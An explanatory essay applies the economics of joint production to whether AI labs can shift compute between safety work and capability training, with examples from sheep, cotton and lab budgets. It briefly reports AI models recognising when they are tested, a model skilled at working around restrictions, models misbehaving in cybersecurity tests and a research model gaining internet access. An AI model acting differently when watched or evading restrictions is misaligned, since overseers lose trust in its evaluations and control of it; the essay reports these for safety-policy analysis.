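# Can an AI lab vary safety work and capability training independently?

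## What does a frontier lab produce when it trains models and does safety work?

A frontier AI lab, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. These companies work to make their models more capable, and they also do safety work, which aims to keep the models from causing harm. Both kinds of work use largely the same chips, staff and trained models. Economists call it joint production when one process, or one set of shared inputs, yields two or more products, as a sheep yields meat and wool. Some joint products always come in the same ratio, while for others the producer can change the ratio at some cost. The distinction is important for AI policy because proposals to slow capability work, or to make labs spend more on safety, assume an answer about which kind labs produce.

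### How a lab makes a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that a training program adjusts until the model predicts text well. The leading companies publish little about how they do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, lists this gap among its main concerns about the evidence. One of the fullest public records comes from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which released six models with their training data, code and logs, and described the whole process in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest of the six has about 375 billion parameters and competes with other strong open models.

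The process starts with pretraining. The training program shows the model text in small pieces called tokens and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next one. For its largest model, the K2 Team used 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. Older models can supply some of this text, and the K2 Team's software generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of it. Pretraining takes most of the compute (chip time) used to train a model. At the leading companies it occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The K2 Team then trained its model the same way on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of AI agents at work.

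Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves and reasons. In supervised fine-tuning, the lab trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the lab adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The K2 Team ran reinforcement learning separately in five fields, including scientific reasoning and tool use. It then merged the five resulting models into one and finished with supervised fine-tuning. All of its post-training took 13.3 days. Post-training needs less compute than pretraining, but it needs a lot of human labour because people have to write the examples, build the tasks and decide what counts as a good answer.

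A lab tests its model throughout development. The K2 Team, for example, found in testing that its merged model performed poorly with unfamiliar agent software, so it aimed the last round of fine-tuning at that weakness. Before release, a lab builds the model into a system with a chat window, access to tools, and filters that block dangerous requests or answers. After release, it monitors how people use the system and corrects faults.

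Staff are an input at every stage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the work into engineering (code, infrastructure and supervising training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). Models now do much of this work too. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. A trained model is therefore both a product of the lab and an input to its work.

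The training runs that produce released models account for a small share of a lab's spending on research compute, which covers experiments, training, evaluation and safety research but not serving customers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that these runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The rest went to things like trial runs, synthetic data and basic research. For scale, Josh You estimated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026.

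### Three kinds of safety work

Evaluation means testing a model to learn what it can do or how it tends to behave. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one design. Testers ask novices to work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without the model's help. They use the difference in success rates to estimate how much the model adds to the danger. The test does not change the model's weights.

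Interpretability research uses a model's internal activity to work out what the model is computing and why it answers as it does. Anthropic used it to check whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could tell that it was being tested. An investigator using tools that read the model's internal states went through transcripts of test sessions, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts linked an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for the slightly earlier Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction, leaving readers unsure how far to discount the company's other safety tests.

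Safety fine-tuning is post-training aimed at a model's conduct. A lab might reward the model for refusing to help with a weapon. Unlike an evaluation, this training changes the model's weights. Anthropic sometimes tests a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the lab's tests of the model, describes using such a variant to measure how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Capability training also takes place during post-training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* lists both better reasoning and the prevention of malicious answers as things that post-training can achieve.

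Safety work also includes filters and monitoring, which act on the system around the model. Developers increasingly combine these safeguards with safety training so that the failure of any one does less damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

### Four meanings of "safety output"

Someone who asks how much safety a lab produces may have any of four quantities in mind.

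The resources a lab spends are the easiest thing to count, but they are a poor measure of what it produces. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). It cautioned that safety research usually needs far less compute than frontier training, so the share doesn't directly measure total safety effort (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

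Most safety tests measure properties of one model, such as how often it refuses harmful requests or how easily a trick gets past its training. A single score can hide important differences between models. The K2 Team ran nearly identical chat safety tests on its new flagship and its previous model, and both averaged 0.901. The older model was better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training (0.967 against 0.918). The newer one was much better at answering harmless requests that merely looked suspicious (0.800 against 0.637). The team warned against calling either model "safer" based on one number. Good conduct in chat also did not carry over to other settings. The new flagship scored 0.976 on refusing harmful requests in conversation, but it fully refused only 58.2% of direct malicious requests when it worked as an agent with files, code and a browser.

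After a lab retires a model, it keeps the knowledge that carries over to later models. That knowledge can be cheap to get and hard to value. Anthropic had AI agents research whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored them by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, for roughly $18,000 of compute. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the score is a poor measure of how much lasting knowledge the lab gained.

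A lab can also reduce the chance of harm, which is presumably what everybody ultimately wants. No test can measure this reduction directly, because it depends on the model, the safeguards around it, who uses it and for what, and what other labs do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as a single model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone may use Fable. Mythos has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. Although the weights are the same, giving a malicious stranger Mythos would be more dangerous than giving them Fable.

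A model can be better aligned than its predecessors and still pose more risk, as happened with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged it the best-aligned model it had released, meaning roughly that its conduct came closest to what the company intended, but also judged that it carried the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* identifies this as one of the most important admissions in the model's system card. The risk was greater because a more capable model can do more harm when it fails. Anthropic's risk report added that people were using Mythos Preview with more autonomy than any earlier model, and that its skill at software and hacking made it better at working around restrictions. The company compared the case to mountaineering, where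 a careful, experienced guide may expose clients to more danger than a careless novice because the experienced guide takes them on harder climbs.

Better information can also raise a lab's estimate of risk. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

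### The question, and what depends on it

If a lab produced safety and capability (what its models can do across tasks) in strictly fixed proportions, it could not use a given stock of chips, people and trained models to get more of one relative to the other. Neither could rise without the other. One sound example of either rising alone would disprove the strict claim.

Whether Mythos Preview is such a counterexample depends on what safety means. If it means a lower chance of harm, capability rose while safety, in Anthropic's judgement, fell. But if it means good conduct on tests, both rose together, as they would if a lab produced them in fixed proportions. The question hardly arises for resources, because managers choose whether to use an hour of chip time for safety tests or for pretraining. It is harder to answer for the other three meanings.

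Refuting the strict claim would not show that a lab can increase one product without changing the other. A trained model, unlike an hour of chip time, can serve a safety team and a capability team at once, and each team may use what the other learns. In many intermediate cases, a lab can change the mix but has to give something up to do it.

Where labs fall in that middle ground matters partly because it affects what budgets can achieve. If every project produced safety and capability in the same ratio, moving money from capability to safety would achieve nothing. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the US government could require labs to spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25%, on safety research with published results. The group expects most research to mix safety and capability, and in its modelling it assumes that the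 25% would advance capability as much as a further 5% of compute spent directly on capability. The proposal depends on something like this assumption being true, because the requirement would not slow capability progress if the 25% advanced capability as much as ordinary capability research would.

Calls to slow capability work depend even more on whether labs can vary safety and capability independently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs should improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In November 2026 he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this does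 not go nearly far enough. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible and thinks that very low risk would take many years of slowdown. The two disagree about how much time is needed and whether the United States can gain it without an international agreement, but both proposals require safety knowledge to keep growing while capabilities grow slowly or not at all. If safety and capability could only advance in a fixed ratio, a slowdown would hold back safety by the same factor and the extra time would be worth very little.

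Amodei concedes that a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people to any significant degree or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His remark also gives some support to the claim that a safety-minded lab must stay at the frontier, because if useful research needs the strongest models, a lab that falls behind won't have the models it needs to study. That claim is about what a lab can produce, and evidence can count for or against it.

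*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also argues for staying in front, because a leading lab can do more to move its rivals towards better practice. For example, job candidates may tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice won them over. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. His argument depends on a lab's influence rather than on what it produces, so it could hold even if safety researchers can work well with last year's models.

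## How do economists tell fixed from variable proportions?

Economists first needed the distinction to explain prices. Competition tends to push the price of a good towards what it costs to make, but when a single outlay makes two goods, that rule can't set the price of each. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the example of a gasworks, which turns coal into gas and also leaves coke, a solid fuel. The two prices together have to cover the cost of the works, and Mill argued that demand determines how much each contributes. If buyers don't want all the coke, its price falls, the price of gas has to rise, and output settles where buyers want the two products in the ratio in which the works makes them.

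Mill also listed mutton and wool, but only "in a more partial sense". Sheep are a weaker example of fixed proportions because a farmer can change the ratio of mutton to wool by keeping a different breed.

### Fixed proportions

Suppose that a process runs in batches. Each batch costs c and yields a units of one product and b units of another. A producer who wants at least q1 units of the one and q2 of the other needs q1/a batches to get the first amount and q2/b batches to get the second, and has to run whichever number is larger. The cost is therefore

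C(q1, q2) = c × max(q1/a, q2/b)

Cotton is close to a real case of fixed proportions. According to Henderson's *Supply and Demand*, the plant yields about two pounds of seed for every pound of lint (the fibre), and the planter can't change that. Henderson supposes that a batch of one pound of lint and two pounds of seed sells for 14.4 cents, roughly what it costs to grow. If a planter supplies 100 pounds of lint and 200 pounds of seed, one more pound of lint means growing another batch, for 14.4 cents. But supplying one pound less lint and the same amount of seed saves nothing, because the seed still requires all 100 batches. The marginal cost of lint (what one more or one fewer unit adds or saves) is therefore 14.4 cents for an increase and zero for a decrease. Seed has the same problem, so only the bundle has a single marginal cost.

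Jensen (1973), in *The Role of Cost in Pricing Joint Products*, derives the general result. Write v1 and v2 for the share of the joint cost that one unit of each product bears. All that cost requires is

a × v1 + b × v2 = c

One equation cannot determine two unknown prices. In Henderson's example, lint sells for 12 cents a pound and seed for 1.2 cents, so one pound of lint and two pounds of seed together sell for the required 14.4 cents. Prices of 10 cents and 2.2 cents would give the same total. An accountant who divides the cost of a batch between the two products without considering demand therefore divides it arbitrarily. If labs really produced safety and capability in fixed proportions, working out how much of a training run's cost was "for safety" in this way would be just as arbitrary.

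Agricultural economists have mostly found fixed proportions rare and not very interesting. Shumway, Pope and Nash (1981) point out in *Allocatable Fixed Factors and Jointness in Agricultural Production* that economists can treat a fixed bundle of products as one product and apply the ordinary theory of a one-product firm. An AI lab with fixed proportions would make a single good, "safety with capability", and could decide only how much of it to make.

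### Variable proportions and Marshall's sheep

When a producer can change the mix of products, economists draw a transformation frontier, a curve showing the most of one product that a given stock of inputs can yield for each amount of the other. *Production of More Than One Product*, a chapter from an agricultural economics textbook, gives the example of a farmer dividing ten units of input between corn and soybeans. If all ten go to corn, the farmer gets 136 bushels. Moving the first unit to soybeans reduces the corn harvest by one bushel and adds ten bushels of soybeans. Moving the last unit reduces the corn harvest by 45 bushels and adds only one bushel of soybeans. The curve bows outward because each crop has diminishing returns.

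The slope gives the rate at which the farmer can trade one product for the other. If g(q1, q2) is the amount of input needed to make q1 and q2, then g stays constant along the frontier, and so

dq2/dq1 = −(∂g/∂q1) / (∂g/∂q2)

The frontier's slope is the ratio of the two marginal costs, with a minus sign because making more of one product means making less of the other. Under fixed proportions, the frontier is a single point. If the producer can throw away a surplus, the frontier becomes a right angle with that point at its corner, where it has no single slope.

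Alfred Marshall observed in *Principles of Economics* that if producers can change the mix of products even slightly, each product has its own marginal cost. In an invented example, a sheep of breed A costs 100 to raise and yields 20 kg of meat and 4 kg of wool, while a sheep of breed B costs 104 and yields 20 kg of meat and 5 kg of wool. Replacing one A with one B gives the farmer the same amount of meat and one more kilogram of wool for an extra 4, so the marginal cost of wool is 4 per kilogram, even though every sheep yields both products.

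The same method gives the marginal cost of meat. Five sheep of breed A yield 100 kg of meat and 20 kg of wool for 500. Four of breed B yield 80 kg of meat and 20 kg of wool for 416. The extra 20 kg of meat costs 84, or 4.20 per kilogram. The two marginal costs account for the whole price of either animal: for breed A, 20 × 4.20 + 4 × 4 = 100. They also give the slope of the frontier. A budget of 10,400 buys 104 sheep of breed A or 100 of breed B. Choosing breed B means 80 kg less meat and 84 kg more wool, or 1.05 kg of wool gained per kilogram of meat given up, which equals 4.20 divided by 4.

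This works only while the farmer wants a mix that some combination of the two breeds can supply. Outside that range the earlier difficulty returns, as we can see from the same numbers if we assume the farmer can discard any surplus at no cost.

| Wool wanted per kg of meat | Cheapest flock | Marginal cost of wool | Marginal cost of meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.20 kg | All breed A | 0 | 5.00 |
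| 0.20 to 0.25 kg | A mixture | 4.00 | 4.20 |
| More than 0.25 kg | All breed B | 20.80 | 0 |

A farmer can produce extra wool for 4 a kilogram up to a point. Beyond that, the cost per kilogram rises fivefold, because the only way to get more wool is to raise more sheep and waste the meat. So evidence that a lab can slightly shift its mix of safety work and capability training doesn't show that it can make a large shift, or that a large shift would cost the same per unit.

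Marshall thought producers could vary the proportions of nearly all joint products, as breeders had done with sheep. When imported wool became plentiful, English breeders developed sheep that put on good meat early but had somewhat poorer fleeces. He argued that if straw had no value, farmers would try harder to grow wheat with more ear and less stalk. Henderson gives a similar example from New Zealand, where farmers kept merinos before refrigeration because they could export wool but not mutton. Once cold storage opened overseas markets in the 1880s, many switched to crossbreds, which carry more meat but produce less wool, and of poorer quality.

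An outsider can sometimes tell fixed from variable proportions without seeing a producer's accounts, by watching what happens to one product when demand for the other rises. More demand for cotton-seed leads planters to grow more cotton, which makes lint more plentiful and cheaper. More demand for mutton has no such predictable effect on wool, because farmers keep more sheep but also change breeds. Yorkshire's mills found merino wool scarcer and more expensive after refrigeration arrived. Henderson hesitated to draw strong conclusions from this because the quality of the wool changed along with the quantity. The same worry applies to AI labs, whose products change in kind from one model to the next.

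### When one product changes the cost of another

Whether the ratio can change is a separate matter from whether making one product affects the cost of the other. A firm that bakes bread and repairs bicycles can vary the ratio freely, but nothing connects the two. Economists call such production non-joint. The cost of making both equals the sum of the costs of making each alone:

C(q1, q2) = C1(q1) + C2(q2)

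Robert Hall proved in 1973 that when a firm buys all its inputs on competitive markets, its technology is non-joint exactly when its costs separate in this way. Scholz (2026), in *Non-Separable Joint Cost Functions and Returns to Scope*, restates the condition as a test on derivatives. The marginal cost of one product must not depend on how much of the other the firm makes, so the cross-derivative ∂²C/∂q1∂q2 must be zero.

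If the cross-derivative is negative, making more of one product lowers the marginal cost of the other, which economists call cost complementarity. In the sheep example, the marginal cost falls in steps. A farmer who wants 80 kg of meat and 22 kg of wool pays 20.80 for the last kilogram of wool, but only 4 if he wants 100 kg of meat instead. Cotton is an extreme case, since the marginal cost of lint drops from 14.4 cents to zero once the planter is growing enough plants for the seed. Complementarity therefore doesn't prove that proportions are fixed. Safety work could lower the cost of capability work, and vice versa, while the lab remained free to choose the mix.

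The derivative test also misses savings from shared fixed costs. Suppose a firm pays 10 for a building and then 2 for each unit of either product. Making ten units of each product costs 50 in one firm and 60 in two separate firms. Economists call this saving an economy of scope. But the marginal cost of each product is always 2, so the cross-derivative is zero. Scholz notes that most research on production functions leaves fixed costs out. That would be a serious omission for an AI lab, whose largest costs include training a model before anyone can use it.

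### Three causes of jointness

The most obvious cause of jointness is technical, when two production processes physically affect each other. Shumway and colleagues give the example of a legume, which leaves nitrogen in the soil and so makes the next year's corn cheaper to grow. Planting a crop that a pest can't live on has a similar effect on a neighbouring crop that the pest can live on. A lab has this kind of jointness if training a model to refuse dangerous requests also changes how well it writes code, since both abilities depend on the same weights.

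Jointness can also arise when the crops don't directly affect each other. Land is an allocatable input, meaning that each acre serves only one use at a time. If the farm can't get more land, growing more wheat leaves less land for barley. Shumway and colleagues showed that this constraint alone generally makes the marginal cost of each crop depend on how much of the other the farm grows.

A small invented example shows how, with land standing in for a lab's chip-hours. Suppose growing q tonnes of either crop on z acres takes q²/z days of labour, so each tonne takes more work when the land is more crowded. On a 10-acre farm, ten tonnes of wheat take 10 days. If the farmer also wants ten tonnes of barley, giving each crop 5 acres minimises labour, and each crop then takes 20 days, or 40 in total. In general, the farmer divides the land in proportion to output, and total labour is (q1 + q2)²/10.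 The tenth tonne of barley adds about 2 days of labour on a farm with no wheat and about 4 days on a farm with ten tonnes of it. The cross-derivative is positive, so growing more of one crop increases the labour needed for an extra tonne of the other.

Replying to Shumway and colleagues (1984), Leathers (1991) pointed out in *Allocable Fixed Inputs as a Cause of Joint Production* that an interdependence in costs need not lead a firm to make both products. If growing wheat raises the cost of growing barley, the farmer has a reason to specialise. In the short run, producing both makes sense only if they cost less to produce together than apart, or if expanding one alone becomes so costly that the farmer does better to start on the other. The two sides were partly using "joint" in different senses. Shumway and colleagues meant that one product's cost depends on the other's quantity, as in the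 example above, while Leathers wanted to know when a firm would choose to produce both.

In a follow-up with the same main title, *Allocable fixed inputs as a cause of joint production*, Leathers (1992) tested this with a 1960 survey of 160 Wisconsin farms. Fixed inputs explained joint production only over a very small range of outputs. Milk and other animal products were cheaper to make together at every level of output, even in the long run, which is consistent with both using inputs such as veterinary knowledge and feed equipment. Leathers's first estimate implied that 154 of the 160 farms should have had no capital, so the published estimate imposes a condition that rules this out.

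Knowledge and equipment of that sort are shared inputs, the remaining cause of jointness. Nehring and Puppe's *Modelling Cost Complementarities in Terms of Joint Production* defines shared inputs as those that become free for every other product once a firm has paid for them to make one. In its example, once BMW has developed its 5-series to sell one model, a second model needs only its own design work and manufacture. The saving equals the cost of whatever the two models have in common. It shrinks as the range grows, because a third 5-series model leaves nothing further to save on developing the series.

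Most data sets don't record shared inputs, which makes it hard to measure how much they matter in practice. *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs* (Koh and Raval, 2025) uses surveys from the 1970s in which large American manufacturers separated the capital and management costs of each line of business from those of the whole firm. About two-thirds of the firms reported shared inputs. In the paper's model, halving those inputs would reduce revenue by 3.4% for the average firm with several lines. This is less than one might expect from the theory, because firms could replace shared inputs with dedicated ones fairly easily. These results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in an AI lab, where a safety team could hardly replace the company's main model with one of its own.

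A trained model is also a shared input, but running a copy of it uses chip-hours. Most safety work therefore uses both the model, which the capability team can still use in full, and chip-hours, which that team could have used itself.

### Why jointness can vanish in the long run

In the short run some inputs are fixed, while in the long run a firm can buy more of everything. If the farmer in the earlier example can rent land at 1 per acre and hire labour at 1 per day, the cheapest way to grow q tonnes of either crop is to use q acres and q days, which costs 2q. Growing ten tonnes of each crop together costs 40, the same as growing them separately at 20 each. The marginal cost of barley is 2 a tonne however much wheat the farmer grows, so the two crops' costs are separate and the jointness caused by the shortage of land has gone. Jointness from nitrogen in the soil, or from a shared design,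 would remain.

This makes the short-run evidence hard to read, because a fixed input can make unconnected products look connected. Scholz derives a test that corrects for it. Let K be the amount of the fixed input, and let subscripts stand for derivatives of the short-run cost function. The underlying technology is non-joint if and only if

C12 × CKK = C1K × C2K

The condition holds when reallocating K accounts for the entire link between the two products. The farm meets it, because its short-run cost is (q1 + q2)²/K and both sides of the condition equal 4(q1 + q2)²/K⁴. Under the ordinary test, the same farm would count as joint because C12 is 2/K rather than zero.

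Fixed inputs can also hide a real link between products. Asunka and Shumway, in *Allocatable Fixed Inputs and Jointness in Agricultural Production*, used data on American agriculture from 1949 to 1991 and found that livestock and grain each depended on the prices of other products in the long run. When they held land and farmers' own labour fixed, the dependence seemed to disappear, apparently because competition for land had offset a real complementarity. Similarly, safety research at an AI lab might help capability research technically while also taking chips from it, and someone who saw only the net effect might conclude that the two were unrelated.

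Real firms fall between the two extremes, since they can usually get more of an input by paying extra. Scholz models a firm that rents additional capital at a premium and sublets what it doesn't need at a discount. When output changes moderately, the firm keeps the same amount of capital, as if capital were fixed. The larger the premium, the wider the range of output over which it does this. A lab that has to pay well above the usual rate for chips at short notice would behave the same way.

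The long run also differs between one firm and a whole industry. A single farm can rent land from its neighbours, but a region can't, so Shumway and colleagues treat a region's farmland as fixed over very long periods. Likewise, one lab can outbid another for chips, but if chip factories limit the total supply, all labs together can't escape the trade-off as quickly as a single lab can.

### Free disposal

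The formula for fixed proportions assumes that a producer can discard a surplus at no cost (free disposal). If nobody wants cotton-seed and the planter can leave it in the field, the price of lint has to cover the full 14.4 cents. If the planter has to pay half a cent a pound to get rid of the seed, the price of lint has to cover 15.4 cents. Marshall observed that a producer has no reason to alter the proportions only when one of the products is worthless and costs nothing to remove.

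A lab can, in a sense, dispose of capability by training a model and not releasing it. Even a lab that can only produce safety and capability in fixed proportions could then offer the public a different mix from the one it made. A weak but well-behaved product on the market is therefore poor evidence about which mixes the lab can produce.

Withholding a model is far from free disposal, because the lab gives up revenue and still has the model. It does much to prevent misuse by outsiders, but someone may steal the weights, the model may misbehave inside the company, and staff may use it to build its successor. Deleting the weights would remove most of these risks, though the staff would still know how they made them. Withholding the model is therefore somewhat like disposing of its capability if the worry is that the wrong people will use it, but it disposes of very little if the worry is how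 quickly the field advances.

### A test for an AI lab

These ideas lead to a simple calculation. Let x be the compute that a lab spends on capability research and s the compute it spends on safety research. Let t be the spillover rate, the capability gain from one unit of safety compute as a fraction of the gain from one unit of capability compute. The lab's effective capability compute is then

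E = x + ts

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has a research pool of 1 and uses 0.06 of it for safety, close to the share that Anthropic estimated for one week in July 2026. If t is 0.3, effective capability compute is 0.94 + 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.958. If the lab then doubles its safety compute to 0.12, the effect on capability depends on where the extra chips come from.

| | Safety compute (s) | Capability compute (x) | Research pool | Effective capability compute (E) |
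|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.958 |
| After, if capability research pays | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.916 |
| After, if customers pay | 0.12 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 0.976 |

The same safety work lowers E by about 4% if the chips for it come from capability research, but raises E by about 2% if they come from serving customers, who then get slower or more expensive service.

If the extra safety compute comes from capability research, x = 1 − s, so E = 1 − (1 − t)s. More safety compute then raises capability only if t is greater than 1, which would mean that safety research advanced capability faster than capability research did. If the compute comes from serving customers instead, x doesn't change and each unit of s adds t to E, so more safety compute raises capability whenever t is greater than 0. If a fraction k comes from capability research and the rest from elsewhere, each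 extra unit of safety compute changes E by t − k, which raises capability when t is greater than k. With t at 0.3, a lab that took less than 30% of the new safety compute from capability research would speed up capability progress.

So people who agree about the spillover can still disagree about how safety spending affects capability, because they assume the chips come from different places. The AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25% of compute on safety would advance capability as much as spending a further 5% on it directly, which implies t = 0.2. Whether a 25% requirement slows a lab down then depends on whether the lab meets it by cutting capability research or by adding chips. This distinction can also blur over time, because if worse service drives customers away and the lab later buys fewer chips, capability research loses some compute too.

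The formula is crude. It uses one value of t for all safety work, although t may differ greatly between an evaluation and a round of safety fine-tuning, and would be negative for fine-tuning that weakens a model. It also treats an hour of safety compute as equally valuable whatever model the safety team has available to study. But the direction of the result doesn't depend on how compute turns into capability, as long as more effective compute makes a model more capable.

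Capability research can also improve safety, so the test for fixed proportions has to include this spillover too. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that one unit of capability compute adds a fraction u = 0.2 of the safety gained from one unit of safety compute. Effective safety compute is then s + ux. When the lab doubles s at the expense of capability research, effective safety compute rises from 0.248 to 0.296, a gain of 19%, against the 4% loss of capability. The mix therefore changes despite spillovers both ways. It would stay the same whatever the lab did only if both kinds of research yielded safety and capability in the same ratio, which requires t × u = 1. With t at 0.3, u would have to be about 3.3, so a unit of capability compute would have to do more than three times as much for safety as a unit of safety compute.

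## How do labs divide compute between safety and capability, and can they change the split?

The 6% in the last calculation comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026. The figure is Anthropic's estimate of the share of its AI research and development compute that went to safety work from 13 to 20 July. Anthropic says it tracks compute because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

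To measure safety's share of compute, someone has to decide which jobs count as safety work, and many jobs serve both safety and capability. Even if every job were sorted correctly, the share would depend on what else the lab was doing that week. Suppose a lab has 100 chips for research, with 6 on safety, 40 on a large training run and 54 on everything else. When the run ends, the lab lends its 40 chips to the product team. Safety's share of research chips rises from 6% to 10% (6 of 60), although safety researchers are running no more experiments than before. An outsider who sees only one week's figure can't tell whether that week was typical.

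Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that labs publish a breakdown of all their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check it, which would largely solve the problem. Their breakdown also lists idle chips and the classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse as separate categories. Most people would call those classifiers safety work, but they run alongside the product, so measuring safety as a share of research compute leaves them out.

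Safety compute can also grow while its share of research compute falls. You estimated that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year. If its research compute grows at the same rate, the company could let safety's share fall from 6% to 3% over a year and still double its safety researchers' compute.

Anthropic expects its compute numbers to change if labs agree to control the pace of frontier development, and it plans to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor them. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety, among other measures. Anthropic evidently thinks managers or regulators can set the share of compute that goes to safety.

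### Research compute, all compute and all spending

Six per cent of research compute is a smaller share of a lab's total compute, and an even smaller share of its total spending. Epoch AI estimates, from reporting by The Information, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers. It derived the second figure from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, treating the other 60% of revenue as the cost of running the models. The two figures add up to $6.8 billion, which matches The Information's figure for Anthropic's cloud spending that year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses that cloud spending figure in a separate estimate. Anthropic's total expenses were about $9.7 billion.

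The table applies the July 2026 share to these 2025 figures, so it gives only a sense of scale. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 exceeded its bill for all of 2025, and the proportions may have changed too.

| Base | Anthropic's spending in 2025 | Research compute as a share of the base | Safety compute as a share, if it were 6% of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1 billion | 100% | 6% |
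| All compute | $6.8 billion | 60% | 3.6% |
| All expenses | $9.7 billion | 42% | 2.5% |

The last column covers only chips, so a lab that employs many safety researchers could spend well over 2.5% of its budget on safety.

OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI, whereas research had a larger share in 2024. OpenAI's total compute more than quadrupled as the shares changed, from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. Even if research had used every chip in 2024, half of the later total would be more than twice as much. OpenAI could therefore change the shares just by deciding where the new chips went. Taking chips away from a team that already has them is harder, and there is less evidence on that.

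### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company said this work would receive 20% of the compute it had secured by that July, spread over the four years.

In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team, moving its members to other research groups. Some alignment research continued elsewhere in the company. When he left, Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20%.

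Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety's share of its compute could have fallen steeply, because compute "secured to date" was a fixed amount and the company's total kept growing. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute at about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, a fifth of which is about 21,000. If the team had used that many continuously, it would have had 5% of OpenAI's compute a year later and just over 1% at the end of 2025. These shares would be higher if "secured" included chips on order, and the pledge didn't specify how OpenAI would spread the compute over the four years. The minimum that the AI Futures Project proposes is a share of a lab's current compute, so it would grow with the total. Auditors inside the company would check it.

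The episode shows little about what labs can do, because OpenAI had the chips and, if Kahn's sources were right, its managers preferred to use them for something else.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

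This pause cut safety work as well as capability work, because evaluation is safety work. That is hard to avoid when the worry is that a model will escape, since testing a model requires running it, just as training does. For those eleven days, OpenAI's use of its strongest models fell for both safety and capability work, much as output of the two products would fall together under fixed proportions. But the pause applied only to the most capable models, so the company could still do safety research on others.

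OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also reviews each model before staff may use it and again before release. These added safeguards may well have made its research safer, but they don't show whether OpenAI assigned more chips or people to safety research.

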